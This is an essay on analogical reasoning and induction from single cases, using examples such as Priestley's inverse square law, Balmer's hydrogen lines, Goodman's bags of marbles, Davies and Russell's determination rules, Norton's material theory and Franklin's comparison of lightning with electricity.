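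Many people found the precedent convincing by itself. Falconer (2026), in *History, mathematics and physics*, attributes this to the success of Newton's law, and Whewell wrote that it was "impossible not to conjecture beforehand" that electricity would follow the same law. But William Snow Harris, one of Britain's leading electricians, maintained into the 1860s that the fundamental electric force weakened in simple proportion to distance. Pointing to gravity could not have settled the disagreement, because Harris did not dispute the law of gravitation.

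### From the square to the cube

In mathematics, an arguer can sometimes prove the law about laws. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this theorem as the source case for the conjecture that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The source case covers infinitely many rectangles, but it is a single theorem about only two dimensions.

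Both results follow from the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means. For positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$,

$$\sqrt[n]{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}\;\le\;\frac{a_1+a_2+\cdots+a_n}{n},$$

and the two sides are equal only when all the numbers are. For a rectangle with sides $x$ and $y$ and perimeter $P$, apply it to the two sides. This gives $\sqrt{xy}\le P/4$, so the area is at most $(P/4)^2$, and only the square reaches it. For a box with sides $x$, $y$ and $z$, apply it to the areas of the three different faces, $xy$, $yz$ and $zx$. Their product is the square of the volume $V$, and their sum is half the surface area $S$, so

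$$V^{2/3}\le\frac{S}{6}.$$

Only the cube reaches this limit. Someone who has this proof has no further use for the rectangles.

Before the proof, the analogy was weaker than it looks in hindsight. It wasn't obvious whether the perimeter should correspond to the surface area of the box or to the total length of its edges, though the cube is optimal either way. And plenty of truths about flat figures fail for solids. Any polygon can be cut along straight lines into pieces that form any other polygon of the same area, but Max Dehn proved at the start of the twentieth century that the same can't be done with flat cuts for a cube and a regular tetrahedron of equal volume. So "what holds in the plane holds in space" is false as a general law, and the conjecture about cubes had to rest on a narrower law.

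### Atoms as musical instruments

The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had a precedent at least as well established as Priestley's. A stretched string produces a lowest note of frequency $\nu_1$ and overtones at two, three and four times that frequency, so $\nu_n=n\nu_1$. If atoms vibrate in the same way, the frequencies of the light they give off should also be whole-number multiples of a lowest frequency.

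For a while this seemed to work. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney noticed that three of hydrogen's four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were high overtones of a single note. But on the same scale the fourth line comes out at 30.24. Arthur Schuster then looked for whole-number ratios in the spectra of several metals, and reported in 1881 that they occurred about as often as they would by chance.

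Johann Balmer found the real pattern in 1885. The frequencies of the hydrogen lines are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{n^2},\qquad n=3,4,5,6.$$

Multiplying these four values by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's ratios were exact, but they follow from a quite different formula. Quantum theory later explained why. An atom gives off light when it drops from one energy level to another, and the frequency depends on the *difference* between the two levels. Each spectral line therefore comes from a pair of levels, and no part of the atom has to vibrate like a string.

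The false generalisation was that anything that gives off a set of sharp frequencies is a vibrating body whose frequencies follow the pattern of a musical note. Many observations of strings and organ pipes supported the laws of sound, but they couldn't show that light from atoms followed the same laws. There were counterexamples even within acoustics, since the overtones of drums and tuning forks are not whole-number multiples of their lowest notes. A physicist who had stated the generalisation would have had reason to doubt it before anyone measured a spectrum.

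A second precedent doesn't guarantee that an analogy will hold either. Sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must also have a medium, which they called the ether. *The Material Theory of Induction* counts this among the failures of analogy, since physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity. Norton argues there that a good analogical inference depends on a fact that covers both systems, and that people should investigate this fact directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in cases like the cube and the spectral lines, the covering fact is what the investigator is trying to discover. This is a fair objection to using Norton's view as a guide, but people can often test a proposed generalisation on other cases before they know whether it is true, as in the case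 of the drum.

### The same equation twice

Sometimes two laws have the same mathematical form. Ohm's law relates the voltage difference along a wire to the current in it, and Poiseuille's law relates the pressure difference along a pipe to the flow of liquid through it. (The liquid must be viscous and the flow smooth.)

| | Wire | Pipe |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the flow | voltage difference $\Delta v$ | pressure difference $\Delta p$ |
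| What flows | current $i$ | volume per second $\dot V$ |
| Law | $\Delta v=iR$ | $\Delta p=\dot V k$ |
| Resistance, for length $L$ and radius $r$ | $R=\dfrac{\rho L}{\pi r^2}$ | $k=\dfrac{8\mu L}{\pi r^4}$ |

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the metal resists current and $\mu$ is the viscosity of the liquid.

Whatever follows from the shared equations holds in both systems. In both, nothing is lost where lines join, and differences in voltage or pressure add up along a line. So two equal wires side by side have half the resistance of one, and so do two equal pipes. An engineer who has worked out a complicated network of wires has also worked out the matching network of pipes. The generalisation behind this is that systems which satisfy the same equations have the same solutions. It is a mathematical truth, so it needs no instances to support it.

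The shared form does not justify conclusions about anything the shared equations leave out. Doubling a wire's radius cuts its resistance to a quarter, but doubling a pipe's radius cuts its resistance to a sixteenth. Someone who applied the rule for wires to pipes would overestimate the resistance by a factor of four. Poiseuille's law also fails when liquid flows fast enough to become turbulent, a limit nobody could learn from studying Ohm's law.

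A shared form can also be worthless as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. In both cases, if the first item matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

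Engineers have a better way of handling an analogy between laws, which is to write it as an equation and measure how well it holds. A hot gas flowing through a cool tube loses momentum to the walls by friction, and it also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy, which Norton describes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, is the claim that the two losses happen by the same mechanism. In numbers, it is

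$$\frac{f}{8}=St,$$

where $f$ measures the friction and $St$ the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate the heat from it. Experiments have shown them when they can. The equation is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for all fluids in smooth flow.

### Campbell on which theories are worth having

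The physicist Norman Campbell gave analogies between laws a more important role. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that a valuable theory must "display an analogy", meaning that its propositions must resemble some known laws. He thought this was necessary because many theories can explain the same observed laws. He said that only its analogy distinguished Joseph Fourier's theory of how heat spreads from the many others that might be proposed.

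Priestley's cup is a small version of this problem. If the only evidence is a single shell of radius $a$, the inverse square law fits it, and so do the law with $g'(r)=(r-a)^2$ and any number of others. The resemblance to gravity picks out the inverse square law, but an experimenter who had never heard of gravity would also have grounds to prefer it. Each rival gives a special role to a distance that happens to be the radius of the shell on the experimenter's bench. That is ad hoc in Agassi's sense, and a second shell of a different size would test such a law.

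When no such test is available, preferring the theory that resembles known laws means betting that undiscovered laws resemble the discovered ones. That is another law about laws, and it worked for electricity but failed for spectral lines. The Encyclopedia defends a weaker claim than Campbell's. It holds that a good analogy is a reason to take a theory seriously unless something counts against it, such as an inconsistency or a clearly better rival analogy.

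Agassi would have given analogy even less credit. Nerves and telegraph wires both carry messages, and telegraph wires carry electricity, so someone might guess that nerves do too. Agassi called this analogy ad hoc, because no one thinks of applying it to other channels of information. The guess was correct. He allowed that the comparison may have prompted it, but thought that scientists then judge the theory on its own merits and ignore the telegraph.

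## Why one instance is sometimes enough

Keynes took the eggs he wanted to vary from Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. There, Hume asked why people trust a long run of eggs more than a single one, when the later eggs are just like the first. He thought that if reasoning took us from past cases to new ones, it should work as well after one instance as after a hundred. He wrote that he could not imagine any reasoning that draws a different conclusion from a hundred instances than from one of them.

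Almost a century later, Mill pointed out that the number of instances often hardly matters. When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, other chemists believe that every sample will have them, even if the chemist examined only one. They ask for a second experiment only if they suspect a mistake in the first. By contrast, even if every crow on record were black, one trustworthy witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region would outweigh the whole record. "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction," Mill asked, when in other cases countless instances achieve so little? He wrote that anyone who could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

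Mill came close to an answer himself. Europeans had seen only white swans for three thousand years before they found black ones. They had also seen only men whose heads were above their shoulders, though the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported exceptions. Mill thought people were right to go on disbelieving Pliny, because it is more credible that birds vary in colour than that men vary in the position of their heads. This is a belief about which features of a kind tend to vary, and nobody could learn it from swans alone.

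### Goodman's bags of marbles

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* retells an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack. One holds only blue marbles, another only green, and another only white. They then draw one marble from a new bag, and it is red. They can reasonably conclude that the rest of that bag is red too, although none of the earlier bags held a red marble.

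If each earlier bag in a stack held marbles of only one colour, those bags support the claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this an overhypothesis of the narrower claim that all the marbles in this bag are red. Given the overhypothesis, drawing one red marble from this bag is enough to conclude that the rest are red.

Mill's chemist is in the same position, with compounds as the bags, samples as the marbles, and melting points as the colours. Chemists have tested many compounds and found that pure samples of the same compound melt at the same temperature, so one good measurement on a new compound is enough. Nobody has found that members of an occupation all have the same sort of beard, so we can infer little about other philosophers' beards from that of Socrates.

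Hume had described something similar in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, nine years before he published the puzzle about the eggs. He granted that one experiment can establish a cause if every irrelevant circumstance has been carefully removed. We may have only one experiment on that particular effect, but we have "many millions" to convince us that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. That principle is an overhypothesis about everything, and it is too vague to help with the eggs. They looked alike, and the difficulty was knowing whether that kind of likeness mattered to the taste. Mill added that a uniformity need not cover so much, since conclusions about the planets would be safe even if wind and weather were pure chance, as long as the planets were regular.

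### What one marble shows

Suppose that a bag is uniform with probability $u$, and that it is then equally likely to be any one of $k$ colours. Otherwise the bag is mixed, and each marble in it is independently one of the $k$ colours, again with equal chances. The first marble is red. A red first marble was equally likely from either type of bag, so the probability that this bag is uniform is still $u$. If it is uniform, the next marble is certain to be red, and if it is mixed, the chance is $1/k$. Therefore

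$$\Pr(\text{next is red}\mid\text{first is red})=u+\frac{1-u}{k}.$$

With ten colours, the chance of red was 0.1 before anyone drew a marble. If $u$, the probability that a bag holds only one colour, is 0.95, drawing one red marble raises the chance that the next is red to 0.955. If $u=0.05$, it raises that chance only to 0.145. Two people can therefore agree about every detail of the source case and still disagree about how much it shows, because they assign different values to $u$.

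The single marble did nothing to settle *that* disagreement, because it didn't change $u$. A source case can't supply the overhypothesis that would make it convincing. If an Athenian doubted that wars against neighbours all turn out alike, the war with Phocis gave him no reason to change his mind, however badly it went.

More marbles from the same bag do change $u$. If the first $n$ marbles are all red,

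$$\Pr(\text{uniform}\mid n\text{ reds})=\frac{u}{u+(1-u)/k^{\,n-1}}.$$

Someone who starts at $u=0.05$ gives the bag a 34 per cent chance of being uniform after two red marbles, 84 per cent after three and 98 per cent after four. The chance that the next marble is red rises from 0.145 after one red marble to 0.41 after two, 0.86 after three and 0.98 after four. After four marbles, the doubter is more confident than the believer was after one.

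This answers part of Hume's question. Even if each of the hundred eggs is exactly like the first, their similarity to one another is evidence about how much eggs vary, which a single egg can't provide. That evidence matters only to people who were unsure how much eggs vary, so someone who already knew that eggs were uniform would need just one.

The two starting beliefs about swans in Agassi's appendix are the extreme cases of this formula. If every assignment of colours to the flock is equally probable, $u=0$, and seeing a hundred marbles would be as uninformative as seeing one. If the flock is sure to be all one colour, $u=1$. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a range of positions between such extremes as a "continuum" of inductive methods, but Popper and Agassi treated them as hypotheses about the world. This is plainly right for marbles, because $u$ describes the bags and anyone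 who doubts its value can open more of them.

Mill's crows need a slightly richer model, because a species can be neither uniform nor thoroughly mixed. Suppose that one crow in 100,000 is grey. Someone who looks at 10,000 crows at random then has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only black ones, so even that many black crows would be very weak evidence against the existence of grey ones. The people in Mill's example hadn't looked at random either. Their crows all came from explored regions, and the witness's crow did not. If the colour of a bird can change from one region to the next, thousands of crows from one region are in some ways a single instance. (There are in fact grey crows. The hooded crow, common in Ireland and much of Scotland, is grey with a black head, wings and tail.)

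### Giving the source case something to do

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell set out to specify when a program should draw a conclusion by analogy. Their example is two cars of the same make, model, design, engine and year, both in good condition. If one is worth about 3,500 dollars, the other very probably is too, but if one is red, the other could easily be blue. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so their similarity cannot explain why only the argument about price is any good.

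Davies and Russell wanted a further premise that would explain it. The premise had to make the conclusion follow without making the source case unnecessary. "Every car of this description is worth 3,500 dollars" meets the first requirement but fails the second, a defect called *redundancy*, because anyone who knew it could price the second car without hearing about the first.

Each reading of Aristotle's argument about Thebes fails one of the two requirements. If the rule against fighting neighbours is inferred from the war with Phocis, nothing supports the step from one such war to all of them. If the rule is a premise, the war with Phocis is redundant.

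Davies and Russell's way out is the *determination rule*. It states that one property fixes another, without saying which value goes with which. In its simplest form it is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\bigl(F(x)=F(y)\rightarrow G(x)=G(y)\bigr),$$

which means that any two things with the same $F$ also have the same $G$. For the cars, $F$ is the whole description (make, model, design, engine, year and condition) and $G$ is the price. A buyer can be sure of this rule without knowing what any car costs. Add that the source car $S$ and the target car $T$ have the same description, and that $S$ is worth 3,500 dollars, and it follows that $T$ is worth 3,500 dollars. The argument is now a deduction, and it can't do without the source car.

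A determination rule also helps a reasoner choose a source. In one example, a program has to find out which language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is an Italian man of the same height, while Jill is British, female and a little shorter. Giuseppe shares more of these features with Jack, but the program contains the rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss). So it ignores Giuseppe, looks up Jill's language and answers "English".

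### Five candidates for the missing premise

Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn also require that the premise not be redundant, and they add that there must be some way of learning it from experience. They compare five candidates, which look like this when applied to the marbles:

| Premise | Applied to the marbles | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HE1 | Every marble in this bag is red. | redundant |
| HE2 | Either every marble in this bag is red, or none is. | not redundant, but nobody could learn it |
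| HE3 | Every bag in the stack has a single colour. | acceptable |
| HE4 | A marble from this bag is red with probability $\alpha$. | redundant |
| HE5 | HE3 is true with probability $\alpha$. | acceptable when HE3 is uncertain |

HE4 shows that the known instance is still redundant when the rule is less certain. If someone already knows that 90 per cent of the marbles in the bag are red, the red marble on the table doesn't help them predict the colour of the next one.

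The case against HE2 (either every marble is red or none is) is less convincing. Suppose someone tries to confirm HE2 by drawing marbles from the bag. If they are all red, this is evidence that every marble is red, which is HE1 again. If they are all blue, it is evidence that none is red. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn conclude that the observer always ends up believing one half of HE2 and never the either-or claim by itself.

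This shows only that nobody can learn HE2 by looking at the colours in that bag. HE3 implies HE2, because if every bag has a single colour, this bag must be either all red or free of red. So anyone who learns HE3 from the other bags has also learned HE2. Someone could also learn HE2 from a friend who had emptied the bag and reported that all the marbles matched, without mentioning the colour. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) gives a more ordinary example. We might assume that either all the cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge have to pay a toll or none of them do. A visitor who knows how tolls usually work can believe this before seeing any car cross.

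Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn also think that Davies and Russell had only HE2 and overlooked the difference between it and HE3, but the formula in the previous section is HE3 if $F(x)$ is the bag that marble $x$ came from and $G(x)$ is its colour. Their other complaint, that the 1987 paper deals only with rules without exceptions, is fairer.

For uncertain overhypotheses they make a precise claim, which the marbles can test. They hold that the conclusion deserves exactly the same degree of belief as the overhypothesis. At $u=0.95$ this is nearly right, since the next marble is red with probability 0.955. At $u=0.05$ the probability is 0.145, almost three times too high for the claim, because a marble from a mixed bag can be red by chance. Let $H$ be the overhypothesis, $E$ the evidence and $Q(T)$ the conclusion about the target. If $H$ and $E$ together imply $Q(T)$, then

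$$\Pr(Q(T)\mid E)=\Pr(H\mid E)+\Pr(\neg H\mid E)\,\Pr(Q(T)\mid\neg H,E)\;\ge\;\Pr(H\mid E).$$

The conclusion therefore deserves at least as much belief as the overhypothesis, and the two deserve equal belief only if the conclusion has no chance of being true when the overhypothesis is false. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn mention the silly argument that a tiger must be kind because it has a tail, like somebody's kind cat. The idea that tails determine temperament deserves almost no belief, and neither does the conclusion. But an equally bad argument, that the tiger must sleep for much of the day because the cat does and both have tails, has a true conclusion.

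The gap can be much larger if the overhypothesis allows no exceptions. Suppose the stack has 100 bags, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being uniform. The probability that *every* bag is uniform is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, so HE3 is almost certainly false. Yet after one red marble the next is still red with probability 0.955, because only the uniformity of this bag matters. "Nationality determines mother tongue" is also false as it stands, since people emigrate and change their nationality, but a traveller who has met one Hungarian can still make a good guess about the next one's mother tongue.

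### Learning how much things vary

Evidence about $u$ can come from other bags. Suppose that someone begins with no idea what $u$ is, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This person then empties $n$ large bags and finds that $s$ of them are uniform. By a standard result in probability, the chance that the next bag is uniform is now $(s+1)/(n+2)$. With ten colours, this is how much a single red marble from a new bag would show:

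| Bags emptied | Uniform bags among them | Chance that a new bag is uniform | Chance of a second red after one red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The new bag has contributed one marble in every row. All the difference comes from bags that may not have held any red marbles.

This is a small example of a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which uses the rules of probability to learn at several levels at once. Here the lower level is the colour of each bag and the upper level is how uniform bags tend to be. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum published a fuller model of how people might learn overhypotheses. In it, each bag has its own mix of colours, so a bag can be mostly red. The model estimates the overall mix in the stack and how much individual bags differ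 from it. If most earlier bags were nearly all one colour, it predicts that a new bag will be too, so a single marble shows which colour to expect. The researchers also used the model to explain how children could learn that things with the same name usually have the same shape.

Davies had proposed a simpler measure called *uniformity*, the chance that two things of the same kind match, averaged over the kinds already observed. For the marbles, this gives the earlier formula, because two marbles from a uniform bag always match and two from a mixed bag match with probability $1/k$.

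The average should be over kinds, not individuals. Davies imagines someone on a desert island who sees a green bird of an unfamiliar species, the "shreeble". The observer knows ten other species. Nine are highly uniform in colour, and the tenth varies a great deal and is by far the most common. To put numbers on this, suppose that birds in the nine uniform species always match, birds in the tenth match one time in ten, and the tenth accounts for 90 per cent of the birds the observer has seen. Averaging over species gives a 0.91 chance that the next shreeble is green. Averaging over individual birds gives only 0.19, because it counts the variable species once for every bird seen. The shreeble is a new species, so 0.91 is the better estimate. In the same way, a chemist who has tested one compound a thousand times has learned a lot about that compound but rather little about whether compounds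 in general are uniform.

### A general claim that is safer than a particular one

Agassi's limit on the reliability of higher-level generalisations does not apply to those that leave the details open, which can be very well supported. Suppose someone thinks the bags in a stack are equally likely to be all uniform in colour or all mixed. They draw two marbles from each of three bags and get two reds, two blues and two greens. Each matching pair is ten times as probable if the bags are uniform, so the three pairs make the odds 1,000 to 1 in favour of uniformity. After seeing only six marbles, the person can be 99.9 per cent sure that every bag in the stack is uniform.

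Nobody has touched the fourth bag. It almost certainly has a single colour, but the probability that it is all red is only about 0.1, and the same is true for every other colour. The general claim about the stack is therefore much better supported than any claim about which colour this bag is.

Agassi's limit still applies to the three bags the person has sampled, but the support for a claim about one bag doesn't come only from the marbles drawn from it. The two red marbles alone would have made it about 91 per cent likely that their bag was all red. The blue and green pairs raised this to 99.9 per cent, because they were evidence that the bags were uniform. In 2011 the psychologists Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum called a similar effect the "blessing of abstraction". Evidence from many places can bear on one abstract claim, so people may learn it sooner than the particular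 facts that fall under it.

This depends on having several bags. Priestley's contemporaries knew the law of only one force well, so they had opened only one bag.

Language can also help, because people have built many of their words around such regularities. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn observe that an inference from one canary to the next has the same form as an analogy from a canary to an aeroplane. The first seems safer because "canary" is an established category, and such categories survive in the language because their members have so much in common. But a familiar noun doesn't guarantee a good inference, since one small stone is no reason to expect the next to be small. Unfamiliar categories sometimes work very well. You can normally learn little about a stranger from the colour of their shorts, but at a basketball match purple shorts are enough to identify a player's team.

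### Norton's local facts

Norton's view that a good analogy depends on a fact covering both cases is part of a wider theory. Norton (2019) argues in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* that there are no universal rules of induction, and that an inference about a particular subject is good because of facts about that subject.

Norton's main example is effectively a single-case induction. In 1903 Marie Curie reported that crystals of radium chloride have the same form as crystals of barium chloride. She had at first prepared only a few tenths of a gram, yet other scientists accepted the statement as true of radium chloride everywhere. Her samples were also all in Paris and each weighed less than half a gram, but nobody inferred that all radium chloride shares those properties. The good inference and the bad one have the same logical form, as with Galileo's mountains and seas.

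Norton's explanation is that mineralogists had spent a century finding out which properties of crystals generalise. By Curie's time, they sorted crystals into six systems by symmetry and knew that each substance generally belongs to just one. Norton calls this a weakened form of Haüy's principle, after a founder of crystallography. It holds only generally because some substances can crystallise in more than one system, as calcium carbonate does when it forms calcite or aragonite. Curie took the risk that radium chloride was one of these.

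This principle looks very much like an overhypothesis. The substance corresponds to the bag and the crystal system to the colour, and $u$ is high but less than 1. Norton is right that Curie couldn't have worked out what to infer from the general form of a determination rule. "The substance determines the crystal system" and "the substance determines the city" have the same form, and we have to know about crystals and cities to tell which to believe. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn could accept this, since they too make the strength of an analogy depend on the overhypothesis and not on the scheme. Their scheme is still useful for identifying the fact an argument needs.

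A bigger difference is over what makes an inference good. For Norton, an inference is good if the warranting fact is true, even if the reasoner doesn't know it. Suppose someone who knows nothing about Goodman's stack draws one red marble and concludes that the whole bag is red. If the bags are in fact uniform, Norton would count this as a good inference. By the marble calculation, the person was just lucky, because nothing they knew made a uniform bag likely. Both judgments can be right, because the first is about whether the conclusion was well connected to the evidence and the second is about whether this person had reason to think so. Norton grants that in practice people have to rely on their best judgment of the facts.

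Norton also does not object to a redundant source. In *Analogy*, a chapter of his longer book, he returns to Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Galileo saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of the sunlit part. They grew and then joined it, as happens with mountain tops on Earth at sunrise. Norton points out that Galileo could instead have mentioned a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The inference depended on the dark patches being shadows cast by solid objects in straight rays of light. Galileo could have worked out the rest by geometry, without mentioning the Earth. By Davies and Russell's standard, the Earth is redundant here, though it was a convenient way to explain the point to people who had seen a sunrise. Curie's sample, however, was not redundant, because even someone who knew Haüy's principle perfectly would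 have had to look at a crystal of radium chloride to find out its form.

Norton also doubts that probabilities can always measure support. If the evidence is neutral about a claim, we might want to say that it gives little support to either the claim or its denial, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. This isn't a problem in the marble example, because the set-up fixes the chances. But nobody in 1903 could have worked out a precise value of $u$ for crystals, or said that the six systems were equally likely. So for real cases, the formula is a better guide to what would strengthen or weaken an argument than to how strong it is.

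### What supports the overhypothesis

If an observer needs an overhypothesis to infer the rest of a bag from one marble, they seem to need something similar to infer the next bag from the earlier ones. The table of emptied bags is based on the assumption that a single value of $u$ applies to the whole stack. Suppose instead that an observer gives each bag an even chance of being uniform, whatever the others are like. This observer can empty 100 bags, find every one uniform, and still give the next bag a probability of exactly 0.5 of being uniform. This is Agassi's first case, one level higher. The observer learns nothing about the next bag from the others, just as someone with $u=0$ learns nothing about the next marble.

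To learn from the other bags, the observer has to think that bags in a stack may resemble one another. Experience of other stacks could support this belief, but only if the observer thinks that *stacks* may resemble one another, and so on. Hume argued that every conclusion from experience supposes that the future will be like the past, so any attempt to prove this from experience is circular. The same problem applies to Norton's local facts, because mineralogists had to learn Haüy's principle from crystals.

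Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn reply that their account requires only that people have a clear way to test an overhypothesis and decide how far to believe it. They are not trying to provide foundations for all knowledge. Their reply does not answer Hume, but it is reasonable if the aim is to judge particular arguments. A chemist and a critic who disagree about a new compound almost never disagree about whether chemicals behave regularly, so they can look for a level of generality at which they agree and argue from there.

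Starting beliefs also usually matter less as evidence accumulates. After seeing 100 uniform bags, the person in the table, who began with no idea about $u$, gives the next bag a 99 per cent chance of being uniform. A sceptic might have begun by giving each bag only a 10 per cent chance, and held this about as firmly as if they had already seen several mixed bags. Under one natural model, after the same 100 bags the sceptic would give the next one a 92 per cent chance.

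An observer who assumes the bags are independent of one another will never learn to generalise from one bag to the next, however many they open. Opening more bags can correct a wrong idea of how alike the bags are, but only if the observer already allows that one bag might be a guide to another.

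## What a long list of shared features adds

A single case is convincing when there is reason to think that its whole class is uniform. Often nobody has such a reason, because nobody has checked whether other, comparable classes are uniform. People then tend to look for a source case that resembles the target in as many ways as possible, but every feature they add to the description excludes some of the cases they could have learned from.

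Suppose a doctor has the records of 100,000 patients and wants to know whether a new patient will recover. The doctor narrows the records to patients of the same sex, then to those over sixty, and so on. If each added feature fits half of the patients who remain, about 98 are left after ten features and one or two after sixteen. With 98 patients, the doctor can estimate a recovery rate to within about ten percentage points. If only one patient matches on all sixteen features, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, which is too crude to be a useful estimate.

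In return, the narrower class may be less mixed. Each added feature sorts the marbles into smaller bags. If the feature is related to colour, the smaller bags are more likely to be uniform, so $u$ goes up and one marble is stronger evidence about the rest of its bag. Otherwise, the smaller bags are as mixed as the big one was, and the arguer has discarded evidence without gaining anything.

Agassi thought this trade-off might affect whether people call an argument a generalisation or an analogy. He said that writers on method traditionally want a generalisation to rest on a large, random sample and a strictly described population. He suggested that we tend to speak of generalisation when the sample is large and of analogy when the description is strict, though he offered this only as an impression and said that one could construct examples either way. A chemist who measures one pure sample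 of a compound has a very strict description and the smallest possible sample, yet most people would call the conclusion a generalisation.

Agassi's view that the two have the same logic doesn't tell the doctor how many features to add.

### When nobody knows which features matter

If the doctor knew which features affect recovery, it would make sense to match the patients on those and ignore the rest. A long list of shared features is most useful to someone who doesn't know, because a longer list is more likely to include the features that matter.

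Suppose that 20 features describe the source and the target, and that 3 of them, nobody knows which, settle whether a thing has the projected feature. The arguer knows that the two cases share $s$ of the 20. If we treat the shared features as a random draw, the chance that they include all 3 relevant ones is

$$\frac{\binom{s}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}}=\frac{s(s-1)(s-2)}{20\cdot 19\cdot 18}.$$

The middle column of this table gives the results, and the columns beside it show what happens if 1 feature is relevant, or 10.

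| Shared features, out of 20 | 1 relevant | 3 relevant | 10 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | less than 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

With 3 relevant features, the last few likenesses are worth much more than the first few. Going from 5 shared features to 6 adds less than 0.01 to the chance, while going from 18 to 19 adds 0.13. So a long list helps most when it is nearly complete and very few differences remain. (These figures are minimums for the conclusion itself, since a target that differs in some relevant way may still have the projected feature for another reason.)

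The table also shows that a match is weaker evidence when the outcome depends on more features. The outcome of a war probably depends on many things, so even a close match with an earlier war may be weak evidence about the next one. Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten of their known properties, the odds are nine to one that they will agree in any given property that derives from those. These odds correspond to the 0.90 in the table, and they are correct only if the derived property depends on a single feature.

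Stuart Russell, who proposed the determination rule with Davies, published a fuller analysis of this kind in 1986. People who studied analogy had usually assumed, without justification, that the most similar source was the best one to use if they knew nothing about which features were relevant. Russell assumed only that the descriptions of the source and the target included some relevant features, and worked out the probability that a given source would lead to a correct conclusion.

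Russell then compared his predicted curve with data that the psychologist Roger Shepard had collected on people and animals, and found a close match. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a key of one colour will peck at keys of similar colours, but less often as the colours get further apart. Shepard argued for a universal law in which this tendency falls off exponentially. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that Shepard's original version covered only generalisation from one known thing to one new thing, which is also the situation of someone with a single source case.

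A small change to the 20-feature example shows where an exponential curve could come from. Instead of fixing the number of relevant features at 3, give each feature an independent 0.15 chance of being relevant, which makes 3 relevant on average. If the source and the target differ in $d$ features, the chance that none of those differences matters is

$$(1-0.15)^d=0.85^d.$$

That is 0.20 for ten differences, 0.44 for five and 0.72 for two. Each further difference removes the same fraction of the remaining chance.

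The match with Shepard's data shows that people and animals behave roughly as if they were making this calculation, but not that they are right to, because the calculation assumes that the description includes the relevant features. Russell himself concluded that the usefulness of similarity seems to rest on very basic assumptions about how we represent things.

### Lists that are longer than the evidence

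People list the features they can easily see, so real lists are almost never random draws. The features that matter may be hard to see. If even one of the 3 relevant features is hidden, a list of only visible features cannot include all 3, however long it is.

Read thought that when we don't know the causes behind a regularity, we should extend it only to places where the circumstances *on the whole* are very similar, because the same causes are then likely to operate there. His example shows how this can fail. A naturalist travelling east from Singapore through Sumatra, Java and Borneo would have found mammals like those of Asia on every island, and might have expected more of them in New Guinea. But the native mammals there are largely marsupials, like those of Australia.

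The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace found the reason in the depth of the sea. Shallow water separates Borneo from Asia and New Guinea from Australia, so each pair was probably joined by land fairly recently, but the water between the two groups is deep. Wallace remarked that Borneo and New Guinea are physically about as alike as two countries can be, with the same hot, wet forests, while Australia is mostly dry and open. Anyone who counted similarities on land would have matched New Guinea with Borneo. The relevant feature was the depth of the water between them, which few people would have thought to list.

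Features also come in groups. If two countries are both rich, both are likely to have good roads, many cars and high life expectancy, so someone who lists these as four likenesses has learned little beyond the first. Suppose that an arguer lists 15 likenesses, but they are really 5 features, each noticed in three ways. The chance that the list includes all 3 relevant features is then $\binom{5}{3}/\binom{20}{3}$, which is less than 0.01, instead of the 0.40 for 15 separate features.

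An arguer who already wants the conclusion can do worse, by searching for likenesses and stopping before reaching the differences.

### Lightning and the planets

One of the best-known lists of shared features is Benjamin Franklin's comparison of lightning with the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced by rubbing glass. John Lining, a correspondent in Charleston, had asked how he came to think of drawing down lightning to find out whether it was electric. Franklin replied in 1755 by copying out a note he had made on 7 November 1749, which lists twelve similarities (*The Works of Benjamin Franklin, Vol. III*). Both give light, and the light has the same colour. Both move fast and in a crooked line. Metals conduct both, and both can exist in water or ice. They crack when they explode, split the bodies they pass through, kill animals, melt metals, set fire to things that burn easily,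 and smell of sulphur.

Franklin also knew that pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, but not whether they attract lightning. Since the fluid and lightning agreed in everything he could compare, he asked whether they probably agreed in this too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

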